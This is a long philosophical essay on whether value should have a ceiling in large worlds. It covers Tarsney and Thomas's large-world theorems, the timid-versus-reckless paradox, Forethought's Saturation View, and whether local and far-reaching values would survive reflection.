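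The argument has two limits. First, value rises in a straight line only when the additions are small compared with what already exists. If a million civilisations already exist, a hundred million more would add only about a hundredth as much value as they would if the straight line continued. Second, the value has to keep rising, however slowly, as civilisations are added. Someone who wants a thousand civilisations and no more has a capped value. If a million exist elsewhere, this person won't gamble on a vast future, but will also see no reason to prefer a modest future to none.

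The shrinking factor also matters when one person holds both kinds of value. Suppose a woman's private wants score 1 when they are fully met, and v(N) is her only far-reaching value. In an empty universe, a thousand new civilisations would be worth half as much to her as all her private wants. If a million civilisations already existed, the same thousand would be worth about a millionth as much as those wants. Her far-reaching value would then be linear, but too weak to outweigh even a small private want, such as a dinner, unless she chose a new common scale for the two values after learning about the existing civilisations.

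### The large-world result

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove a more general version of this point. An axiology ranks outcomes by how good they are. It is additive if the value of an outcome is the sum of what each individual contributes, as in total utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism is not additive, because what one life contributes depends on how well off everyone else is.

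Their example has ten billion people with a welfare of 1 each. We can either raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarianism favours creating new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism favours raising the existing people however many we could create, because raising them brings the average to 2, while creating new people leaves it below 1.5.

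The ranking can change when there is a background population, meaning individuals who will exist at the same welfare whichever option we choose. If their average welfare is zero and we could create 100 billion new people, average utilitarianism favours creating them over improving the existing lives once the background exceeds about 4.3 billion. With a background of a trillion, creating them gives an average welfare of 0.14, while improving the existing lives gives only 0.02.

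In general, as the background grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, which counts each life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level, in this case the average welfare of the background. So do variable-value views, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows, and the total they can add is bounded. Several egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This result requires the whole distribution of welfare in the background, not just its average, to stay the same as the background grows.

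The background size the theorems require depends on the two populations being compared, so no single size is enough for every comparison. Tarsney and Thomas can't give a general threshold for variable-value views. The theorems also apply only where the additive view strictly prefers one option, and they cover rankings of populations, not of gambles.

One view never becomes additive in the ordinary sense, however large the background population. It orders people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. As the background population grows, its rankings come to match those of a view that gives absolute priority to the worse off. For example, if everyone else is at a welfare of 100 and there are enough of them, it ranks two people at 99 above one at 98 and another at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas regard some of the view's implications as crazy.

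Past animals alone may provide a large background population. By a deliberately low estimate, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. If most were small animals with short lives, their average welfare was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so average utilitarianism would give much the same rankings as total utilitarianism. If advanced aliens make up most of the background population, its average welfare could be almost anything.

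These numbers are large compared with the present human population, but not compared with the largest possible future one. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that settling the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. If there were also 5 × 10²⁰ animals with zero welfare, 10³² people with a welfare of 1 would bring the average almost to 1, and doubling the number of people would add almost nothing. The animals are therefore enough to make an average utilitarian care a great deal about creating the first 10¹⁸ people, but the argument needs the aliens for value to keep rising linearly with population up to the largest possible future.

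### Counting only what we add

The obvious way to preserve the bound is to ignore the background, for example by counting only the individuals our actions could affect, which leaves out the past and most of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better and can bring people with identical values into conflict.

In their example, two average utilitarians, Ann and Ben, choose one after the other, and each counts only lives that their own choice could still affect. Ann creates either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the neutral life, Ben doesn't count it, so he creates the one person at 6. If Ann creates the bad life, Ben does count it, so he creates the three people at 5 to dilute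 its effect on the average. Ann's average is 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so she creates the bad life. Both would have preferred the neutral life followed by the three good ones to this outcome.

A different version applies a bounded function to the difference between the universe with our action and the universe without it. The number of alien civilisations cancels out, so the function still flattens as the difference we make grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some level. It is hard to see why anyone who wants the world to be good would choose the dominated option.

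Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain no civilisations or a thousand. The steady plan adds a thousand in either case. The uneven plan adds 2,100 if the universe is otherwise empty but only 100 if it isn't.

| | Otherwise empty | A thousand elsewhere | Average score for the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan: final number | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Uneven plan: final number | 2,100 | 1,100 | 0.38 |

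The uneven plan gives even odds of 2,100 or 1,100 civilisations, and the steady plan gives even odds of 2,000 or 1,000, so the uneven plan dominates. But if we apply the rule n/(n + 1,000) to the difference each plan makes, the steady plan scores higher, because it makes a moderate difference in both cases. If we apply the rule to the final number of civilisations, the uneven plan scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.58.

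This seems a serious objection to a ceiling on impersonal value, but it has less force against someone who openly wants to make a difference themselves. A doctor may want to save at least one life in her career. That wish concerns her own record rather than the number of people alive, and she can reasonably keep it without claiming that whether it is fulfilled measures how good the world is.

### How low the ceiling would have to be

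Even a ceiling on the difference we make has little effect if it is high enough. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), MacAskill considered how high the ceiling would intuitively be. He imagined a version of common-sense utopia that stays within the solar system and ends with the Sun's red giant phase, in about five billion years. Humanity could affect about 10²² stars, so on a linear view this future might have less than one part in 10²² of the value available.

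MacAskill said that this conflicts with his moral intuitions, since it would mean preferring a one in 10²² chance of the vast future, with extinction otherwise, to a certain utopia. He called this the worst problem for classical utilitarianism. He also found it problematic to accept a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size, so his objection isn't only to small probabilities.

Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, replied that a value could have a ceiling and still allow futures many orders of magnitude better than a modest one, provided the ceiling is high. MacAskill agreed in principle, but he thought that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuition, which puts it so low by cosmic standards that a utopia in the solar system would already be more than halfway there. Mogensen also argued that the axioms of expected utility theory require a ceiling when they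 are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. MacAskill accepted this too, though a ceiling of a billion galaxies would satisfy the axioms just as well as a ceiling of one utopia.

Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, asked why the ceiling should fall at any particular number. The view that 10¹² people are wonderful and any more are worthless seemed to him "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". This objection is stronger against a moral theory than against a personal want. A man can want five dinners a week without having to justify the number, but a claim about how good the universe is does seem to need a reason for its ceiling.

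A value that seems bounded can also turn out to be unbounded. Average welfare seems to be capped by the welfare of the best possible life, but that cap might not exist if future technology can extend lives indefinitely and a person's welfare is proportional to their number of happy years. MacAskill imagined giving every resource to one such person. If about 10¹¹ people have ever lived and this one gains 10²⁰ happy years, the average rises by about a billion years. Doubling the resources would double the years gained and so double the rise, which makes average utilitarianism linear in resources even if there are no aliens. The argument fails if one life can hold only a limited amount of good, which may be true for someone who cares about having a complete and well-shaped life.

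### Goods and bads under a ceiling

A large future would probably contain some bad things as well as good ones, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining them. It can apply one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads, then subtract, or it can subtract first and apply a bounded function to the net amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the first method separate aggregation and the second joint aggregation, and they think the first is more natural.

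To compare separate and joint aggregation, let G and B be the amounts of goods and bads, measured in star systems' worth. Suppose value follows the rule x/(x + 1), so that one flourishing star system, roughly a common-sense utopia, is halfway to the ceiling. Separate aggregation applies the rule to G and B individually and subtracts, which gives G/(G + 1) − B/(B + 1). Joint aggregation applies the rule to G − B.

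| Goods (star systems) | Bads (star systems) | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ + 1 | 10¹⁷ | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With separate aggregation, one bad star system among 10²² good ones destroys half the value, and ten destroy nearly all of it. The first bads fall on the steep part of their own curve, while the goods are so close to their ceiling that no number of additional goods can compensate. If the bads had no limit and each bad system subtracted 0.5, three would make the future worse than extinction.

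Some people would accept this, and those who think no amount of pleasure makes up for a planet of torture might see it as an advantage of the view. But it removes much of the reason for wanting a low ceiling, which was to let a modest, imperfect utopia count as nearly ideal. A person with separate caps would be satisfied with a small future only if it contained almost nothing bad.

Joint aggregation can accommodate those ten bad systems, but it gives odd results when goods and bads are nearly equal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads, plus one common-sense utopia around a single star. A million galaxies hold at least 10¹⁷ stars, as in the last two rows of the table. The goods and bads cancel, so the one extra star moves the future from being as good as extinction to halfway up the scale. They find it strange that such a tiny change could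 matter so much. A defender could reply that if goods and bads are interchangeable, the extra star should make the same difference as it would in an empty universe. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a million galaxies of suffering make no difference to how good the future is once the goods cancel them.

Either view must also specify whether there is a limit on how bad things can get. With such a limit, separate aggregation can justify almost any amount of suffering. If a million bad star systems exist, they score −0.999999, and adding any number more can lower the score by at most a millionth. In a world that has no goods yet, adding a hundred-thousandth of a star system's worth would more than offset that drop. Joint aggregation has a similar problem with gambles. In a world near the lower limit, it could recommend a gamble with an even chance of adding enough goods to cancel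 the existing bads and an even chance of adding any amount of further bads.

Without a lower limit on value, joint aggregation tends to favour extinction. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future close to the upper limit of 1 and a 1% chance of a future with a thousand net bad systems, each worth −0.5. The expected value is about −4, so extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that many futures are likely to count as nearly ideal only on bounded views that use joint aggregation and set a low upper limit on the difference we make, and that these views aren't very plausible.

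### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

So far the trouble has come from particular kinds of ceiling. A paradox due to Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, published in 2024, shows that removing the ceiling has a price as well. They argue that any theory of how good uncertain prospects are must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- A reckless theory gives up a sure good, however large, for a tiny chance of something enormous.
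- A timid theory sometimes refuses any gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The argument uses a chain of trades, like the one in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper on the value of whole populations. The first trade swaps a certain, very good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare and a 0.1% chance of nothing, which seems better. Each later trade again multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the welfare by ten. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about one in five billion trillion. A theory is reckless if, according to it, every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, so that the last prospect is better than the first. A theory is timid if, according to it, some trade isn't an improvement and no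 larger prize would have made it one. Anyone who accepts every trade but still prefers the first prospect to the last has to give up transitivity.

The function v(N) is timid. An agent who follows it, starting with a thousand civilisations for certain in an otherwise empty universe, accepts the first three trades, which together give a 99.7% chance of a million civilisations. The agent then refuses a further one-in-a-thousand risk, however large the prize. Many people would find this too cautious for a choice about the whole future, though it looks much more reasonable than accepting all 50,000 trades.

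An agent with the same value function refuses later when the background is large. With a trillion civilisations elsewhere, the agent accepts twelve trades before stopping, and would give up a guaranteed thousand for any chance above about one in a billion of a large enough prize. The agent is still strictly timid, because it would eventually refuse. But over the range that humanity could affect, its choices may be almost as reckless as those of an agent with a linear value function.

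None of the options is comfortable, and MacAskill said at Tremlett's symposium that he had no positive view he was excited about. For most private wants, though, we would expect timidity. A woman with a pleasant house and enough to live on isn't making a mistake if she refuses to take a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin for any amount of money. Her refusal becomes puzzling only when the prize is other people's lives and she claims to value each of them equally.

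### A ceiling for each kind of experience

At the same symposium, a reader asked whether vast numbers of identical lives might be worth less than vast numbers of different ones, since a limited number of people could then account for most of the value available. Forethought develops this idea into a full theory, the Saturation View, which limits how much value each kind of experience can add. The first few instances of an experience add a good deal and near-copies add less and less, so the best worlds contain many different good experiences.

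The theory works in stages. It places every possible kind of experience in a space where similar kinds are close together. Each experience that occurs adds "intensity", in proportion to its welfare, at its own point and nearby. A concave function φ, running from 0 towards 1, converts the intensity at each point into a score. The value of the world is the total score for good experiences minus the total for bad ones:

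V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds,

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensity at point s, and C(s) is the most that point can contribute. The total of all these maximum contributions must be finite, so the value of the world has a ceiling.

In a simplified version, φ(x) = x/(x + 1), which has the same shape as v(N). Suppose there are ten kinds of experience, too different to affect one another's scores. A thousand units of welfare in one kind score 0.999, while a hundred units in each of the ten score 9.9 in total. The total welfare is the same, but the varied world is worth almost ten times as much.

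Forethought presents the Saturation View as an answer to four problems for total utilitarianism. One is that, under total utilitarianism, the best use of fixed resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy being and copy it as often as possible. The Saturation View favours variety instead.

Another is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population in extreme suffering plus enough lives barely worth living could be better than a large population in bliss. The Saturation View blocks this by assuming that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the space of possible experiences, so no number of them can match a wide range of excellent ones. Forethought offers some independent support for this assumption, such as the possibility that creative insight has no barely pleasant form. But it also defends the assumption on the ground that it gives the right results,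 and a critic could fairly object that this builds the answer into the theory. The view still implies a version of the conclusion in which each person's great joys and great sufferings almost cancel out.

Forethought also claims that the view avoids recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. The ceiling makes the view timid instead, but Forethought argues that there is a reason for this timidity, since trades stop being worthwhile once the only way to get ten times as much welfare is to repeat experiences that already exist in abundance. This explains why there should be a limit better than v(N) does, but it is no better at locating that limit.

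Infinite populations are the last of the four. An infinite number of happy people plus one more has the same total as before, so total utilitarianism, in its standard form, can't count the extra person as an improvement. The Saturation View gives every infinite world a finite score. On this view, if a world contains infinitely many copies of one happy life, adding a few very different happy lives still makes it better.

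A large universe is also a problem for a value with this ceiling. If infinitely many civilisations have already filled the whole space of good experiences, nothing we do can raise the score, and Forethought concedes that this may be true of our universe. It suggests measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life would still be an infinitely small improvement. This would rank worlds that otherwise tie, but the improvement would be too small to outweigh anything a person wants for themselves, if both are on the same scale.

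In a universe that isn't full, other civilisations affect how much value we can add only where their experiences resemble ours. If aliens have entirely different kinds of experience, we can count our contribution separately, and its upper limit doesn't change. Forethought expects each life to cover only a tiny part of the space and the curve to stay nearly straight until many close copies exist. One function it suggests, x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k) with k set to 10, departs from a straight line by only one part in 10,000 when it is halfway to its limit.

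These features bring the Saturation View close to total utilitarianism for small or varied populations. They also make it doubtful that the view supports the low ceiling MacAskill found intuitive. Forethought thinks that approaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. A utopia of a hundred billion people lasting five billion years would contain about 5 × 10¹⁸ century-long lives, which is far too few if we count lives. It would contain about 3 × 10²⁶ person-minutes, which might be enough if each minute could count as a different experience. Forethought leans towards counting experiences, but until someone specifies how different two experiences must be to count separately, we can't use the view to determine whether a solar system is nearly as good as a galaxy.

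The hardest problem for this view is suffering. If each kind of suffering also has a ceiling, then once enough of one kind exists, adding more makes things almost no worse. Adding any amount of such suffering along with one barely good life could then be better than doing nothing. If suffering has no ceiling, the view becomes fanatical about suffering, and a tiny chance of enough additional suffering can outweigh an almost certain utopia. Forethought regards this as the strongest argument against the view, and says that any theory with a lower limit will have similar trouble when people maximise expected value.

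### Values that distant civilisations don't affect

The existence of a million alien civilisations doesn't change the background of a local value, such as the wish for five dinners a week or for more oaks in one valley. Tarsney and Thomas's theorems are about views that rank whole populations by everyone's welfare, so they don't imply that wants like these become linear.

The same is true of some far-reaching values that refer to something particular. For example, other species can't satisfy the wish that humanity survive. But if the universe is full of aliens, the wish that intelligent life exist somewhere has already come true, and anyone who holds it has one less reason to care whether humanity survives. Two people who both say they want "life to continue" may not discover that they want different things until they ask what they would think if aliens existed.

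Lukas Gloor, a participant in Tremlett's discussion, defended common-sense utopia by appealing to local values. He argued that it preserves continuity for the people who exist now and, since many of them don't have goals that need vast resources, would give them most of what they want for themselves and their loved ones. He thought other considerations could also matter without completely outweighing this. His defence requires giving existing people's wants a weight that doesn't shrink as the number of possible future people grows. It doesn't require a ceiling on how good the universe can be, so the objections to such ceilings don't apply to it.

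Separate caps also look more natural in a private life than across a galaxy. A mother who has lost a child may find that no number of pleasant dinners makes up for it, because the dinners and the child met different wants. Few people would say she had miscalculated. Private wants can still raise the paradox of the 50,000 trades if they recur without end. Someone who values their life by adding up its days, and who could live as long as they liked, would have to decide how small a chance of a longer life they would accept in exchange for the life they already have.

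## Whether the division would survive reflection

All the tests so far measure what people value now. A man who wants five dinners a week may want something different after three hundred healthy years, or after learning facts that nobody knows today. If his wants would grow as he learned more, a plan that reserves a small, nearby share of the world for them would meet his present wants but not the ones he would develop.

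### Imagining a larger universe

Nardo's evidence that his mundane values are modest is that the part of him that likes weekend parties doesn't care how large the universe is. He doubts this test because of construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), they argue that people think about something more abstractly the farther it is from their direct experience, whether it is distant in time or space, happens to a stranger, or is hypothetical. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks of a couple celebrating their love, but the day before the wedding they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. A question about the whole universe may therefore tell Nardo little about his taste for parties.

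The theory would also give a reason to distrust people's answers about their far-reaching values. Hanson writes in *Beware Far Values* that people stress their basic values and play down practical constraints when they think abstractly, and do the reverse when they think concretely. If so, people's answers to a question about the cosmos might exaggerate how much they care about total wellbeing, as well as hide an appetite for distant resources.

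The evidence for the theory has held up badly. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested the theory's central claim with 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants chose between a concrete description of how someone does an everyday action and an abstract description of why. Locking a door, for example, could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. When people imagined acting next year, they chose the abstract description for 9.4 of 19 actions on average, against 9.1 when they imagined acting tomorrow. That is a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. For distance in space, the figure fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, apparently because the abstract descriptions tended to be more flattering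 and people picked the more flattering description for those close to them.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Inattention can't explain much of the failure, since the estimates barely changed when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17% of participants who had failed a comprehension check. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project, repeated 20 published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Time may have a real effect, but it looks too small to support much of an argument about human values.

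So Nardo has less reason to distrust his test on this ground than he thought. He still has a simpler reason, which is that nobody has ever had a galaxy to use. A more concrete test would be how many parties he would skip to get a galaxy that he could never sell or give away. He might skip none, but he might skip several if the energy of its stars could give him and his friends another million years of weekends. His thought experiment changes the size of the universe without specifying what he would gain from the extra size, and someone who wants a party every weekend could use a great deal of extra time.

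### Why local values might widen

Peter Singer made the best-known argument that reflection widens concern. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that people who have to justify their conduct to others can't just say that it benefits them, so they look for reasons that anyone could accept. Once they have such reasons within their own group, it is hard to explain why the reasons shouldn't apply to outsiders. His earlier essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) used the same demand for consistency to argue that if we ought to ruin our clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, we ought to give up as much to save a child far away, because distance makes no moral difference.

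However, a person can restore consistency by giving up any one of the conflicting beliefs. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Giovanni, who thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs. Singer would have him stop buying suits. But if Giovanni had to choose, he would give up the third belief and accept that the cases differ, which would make his values consistent but still local.

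A parent can also meet the demand without caring equally about every child, if she accepts that every parent has a special reason to look after their own. If she did extend her concern to all children, it would be satiable for each child but scope-sensitive overall. Each child might need only a modest amount to turn out well, but the total she wanted would rise with the number of children, without an overall limit.

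Nardo gives a different reason to expect widening. He thinks that people who discuss science with superintelligent AI systems may come to see the world as physics describes it, with no special "here" or "now" and with blurred boundaries around objects and persons. Caring about one shrine or one valley might then seem arbitrary. But a woman who learns that her house has no special place in physics will still want it not to burn down. Carlsmith examines a related, more general view, on which even knowing all the facts wouldn't settle what to want for its own sake.

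New facts can destroy a local value, though. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about it and would probably just want a real puppy. A pilgrim might lose interest in a shrine after learning that the saint never went there. Neither discovery would make Alfred or the pilgrim care about distant galaxies.

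Selection could widen values without anyone changing their mind. Nardo reports Hanson's argument that competition will eventually favour those who plan far ahead, until they dominate. Forethought describes one way this could happen. Most people prefer to consume sooner rather than later, so those who don't will save more, and their share of wealth will grow. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends enough that its fortune grows at only 3%. After a century the first is about seven times as rich as the second, and after five centuries about 15,000 times as rich.

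This process favors patient people, but Forethought notes that they could be self-interested or devoted to a misguided ideology. A family with satiable wants has little reason to keep saving once it can safely meet them, so the winners would mostly be people who can always use more, including both utilitarians and people who want ever greater wealth for their own dynasties. Selection would therefore make insatiable values more common, but not necessarily far-reaching ones. It would also take time, and Forethought points out that people may settle the most important questions about the future too soon for it to matter.

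### Why people might keep their attachments

Singer's opponents doubt that a reflective person would want their concern to become fully impartial. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of the people in danger, and his wife is among them. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, Williams said, he has one thought too many. She would presumably hope that the first thought was enough. Williams also held that people's deepest attachments and projects give them their reason to go on living, so it is unreasonable to demand that they give these up for the impartial good.

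Singer can accept much of this. Parents usually look after their own children better than strangers would, so even someone who counts everyone equally has a reason to encourage family love. But this justifies the attachment by its good effects for everybody, and Williams thought the husband shouldn't need that kind of justification. Singer and Williams disagree about whether the attachment needs any outside justification, and it's hard to see how further facts about marriage or child-rearing would settle that.

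Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) describes someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. If a saint spends all their time feeding the hungry, they can't also read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Wolf thought few of us would want to be such a person, or want our friends to be. She thought we shouldn't assume this reluctance is a weakness, since moral goodness is one of several things to admire in a life.

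The saint is short of time. A woman with ten billion units can meet her private wants with 23 of them, but her day is no longer than anyone else's. An impartial aim doesn't require her to do the work herself, though, so she can pay other people to feed the hungry and practise the oboe in the afternoon. Her friendships do need her own time, because she can't hire someone to take her place in them. If she is rich enough, keeping her attachments may take very little away from strangers, and Wolf's objection and the impartial aim could both be met.

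Williams and Wolf give reasons for keeping local values, but these reasons don't show that the values are satiable. An oboist, for example, may never be satisfied with her playing. As with Cohen's defence of existing things, whether a modest amount is enough to satisfy a local value depends on what it is an attachment to.

### Values that resist being examined

Some values might also last because their holders refuse to reflect in ways that could change them. Nardo says that he would resist any process of reflection that threatened to disrupt his wish to protect his family, but that he is more willing to take that chance with his exotic values. Forethought suspects that most people today would think the idea of reflecting on what is good makes no sense, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or regard their wiser selves as undesirably alien. In its example, someone buying a birthday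 present for their partner may strongly suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, but they might well buy the present anyway.

People could go further and fix their present values in place. Nardo suggests that those with mundane values might do this because they can foresee that if their values began to depend on scale, they would start competing for resources they don't now want.

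A value that lasts because its holder avoids reflection hasn't been tested. A man who keeps his faith by avoiding every book against it may believe as firmly as one who has read them all, but we learn less about his faith from its survival. But refusing to reflect isn't always cowardice. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this and is deciding whether to read it may see the book as a kind of brainwashing, even though she would think afterwards that it had opened her eyes. She has no neutral position from which to decide which of her two selves is right.

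### Whether far-reaching values would accept a ceiling

The demand for consistency can also give people reason to revise values that have no limit. Suppose a woman believes that a guaranteed utopia is better than a gamble with a one in a hundred million chance of a future a trillion times as large, and extinction otherwise. She also believes that each additional happy life is worth as much as the last, and that a chance of something good is worth its value multiplied by its probability. Together, these last two beliefs imply that the gamble is worth ten thousand utopias, so she has to give something up, just as Giovanni did.

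If she gives up the second belief, her far-reaching value would have a ceiling. If that ceiling were low, both kinds of value would be satiable and would differ only in reach. They would then be easier to satisfy together, but the division would no longer exist in the form Nardo describes.

But she could give up the third belief instead, for instance by ignoring any chance below one in a million. To find out which change better matches her values, we could ask how much better it is to spare two billion people an illness than to spare one billion, when both outcomes are certain. With a low ceiling, such as the earlier rule where a thousand units bring the score halfway to its limit, the second billion adds only half a millionth of the maximum. If she ignores only small chances, the second billion matters as much as the first. Many people who hate long odds would probably still want the second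 billion spared, because they object to a way of treating risk rather than to the idea that every life counts equally.

Ignoring small chances brings problems too. A project might have a one in 100,000 chance of averting a disaster, which is large enough for her to consider. If a hundred people each supply a hundredth of that chance, each contribution falls below her threshold, so by her rule none of them has a reason to take part. Beckstead and Thomas showed that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has some unwelcome feature. More thought may therefore lead her from one uncomfortable view to another, or she may decide to accept the gamble.

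Nardo mentions that exotic values might also shrink if the ethics of infinite worlds undermines total utilitarianism. A utilitarian who came to think that nobody can raise an infinite total might turn to more local values. Nardo thinks this is less likely than mundane values widening, but he doesn't say why. The comparison is difficult because a utilitarian could repair the theory in several ways without making it local.

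### Which reflection counts

People's values change, and not only because they learn better ways to get what they already wanted. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that this has to happen, because nobody starts life with a view about every situation they will meet. A person can replace a value, add a new one, or refine an old one, as when someone who thought honesty meant not telling lies comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep people from hurting one another, and the early feeling doesn't determine which.

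A sceptic can reply that only shallow values change. In Ammann's example, Garry learns to love poetry, perhaps because he wanted pleasure all along and poetry provided it. This may be right about Garry, but the general claim is hard to test, since for almost any change someone could propose a deeper, vaguer aim that stayed the same. It would also leave the question about resources open. If the party-goer's deepest aim is pleasure, he might be content with parties, or he might someday want as much pleasure as a galaxy can produce.

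Values don't always change towards wider concerns, either. Ammann cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose example of an experience that can transform a person's values in unforeseeable ways is becoming a parent. New parents typically gain an intense concern for one particular child. One of Ammann's readers suggested polling people at different ages to settle whether values change. That would show how often people become more or less attached to what is near them, but it couldn't separate the effects of reflection from those of having children or getting old.

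Carlsmith examines the idea that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after an ideal process of reflection. It is hard to say which process is ideal. He considers defining it without reference to what the person already thinks, perhaps as having full information. But full information doesn't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sakes, and the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up valuing. A woman who reads Singer at 20 and Williams at 40 might become a committed impartialist who finds Williams self-indulgent, but she might have found Singer cold if she had read Williams first.

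We could instead let her choose the process by her present standards, but those may conflict with one another as much as her other values do. She might also find that her chosen process requires her to give up something she cherishes, and take this as evidence against the process. Or we could ask which process she would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might look back on the brainwashing as the moment they came to see what matters.

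Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he can't explain to his former self. He says it is a little like happiness but isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but nothing independent of the two of them determines who is right.

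The different processes might still lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible reflective selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. A reader of his essay proposed moving in small steps, with each slightly wiser self approving the next, but thought that even the simplest steps would involve some judgement about values. This suggests asking how many reasonable ways of reflecting would preserve the division. If nearly all did, that would be a good reason to expect it to last. If half did, the woman would have to decide which to trust, and Carlsmith thinks such decisions partly create a person's values rather than discover them. Even if every process led to the same answer, he says, she could still reject it.

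### Whether people would end up in the same place

If reflection led everyone to the same view, whether the division survives would have one answer for everyone. Forethought doubts that people would converge in this way. People with very different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Forethought compares people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are close together whatever directions they took, but this doesn't show that they will be close together after a hundred miles.

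If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, reflection might bring people's beliefs together. But Forethought expects most people to find those truths strange, so they might learn them without acting on them, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, it sees little reason for people who start from different views and reflect in different ways to arrive at exactly the same view. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

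The division could survive within each person even without such agreement. Everyone might still want a modest life near home and something enormous farther away, but the enormous things could differ. The two utilitarians would each regard most of the other's galaxies as wasted. Reflection could then leave each person's local and far-reaching values compatible while creating new conflicts between different people's far-reaching values.

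Nardo guesses there is a 45% chance that the two kinds of value will still call for different resources, and he says that he could easily change his figures with more thought. His estimate only partly concerns whether the division would survive reflection, because he allows that people might divide the resources early, before their values have had time to change, or that both kinds of value might expand together and keep the same distance between them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance of an early division and, if it happens, a 90% chance that the two kinds still call for different resources. Early division would then account for 36 of the 45 percentage points. The other nine would require only a 15% chance that, without an early division, the difference lasts through a long period of reflection.
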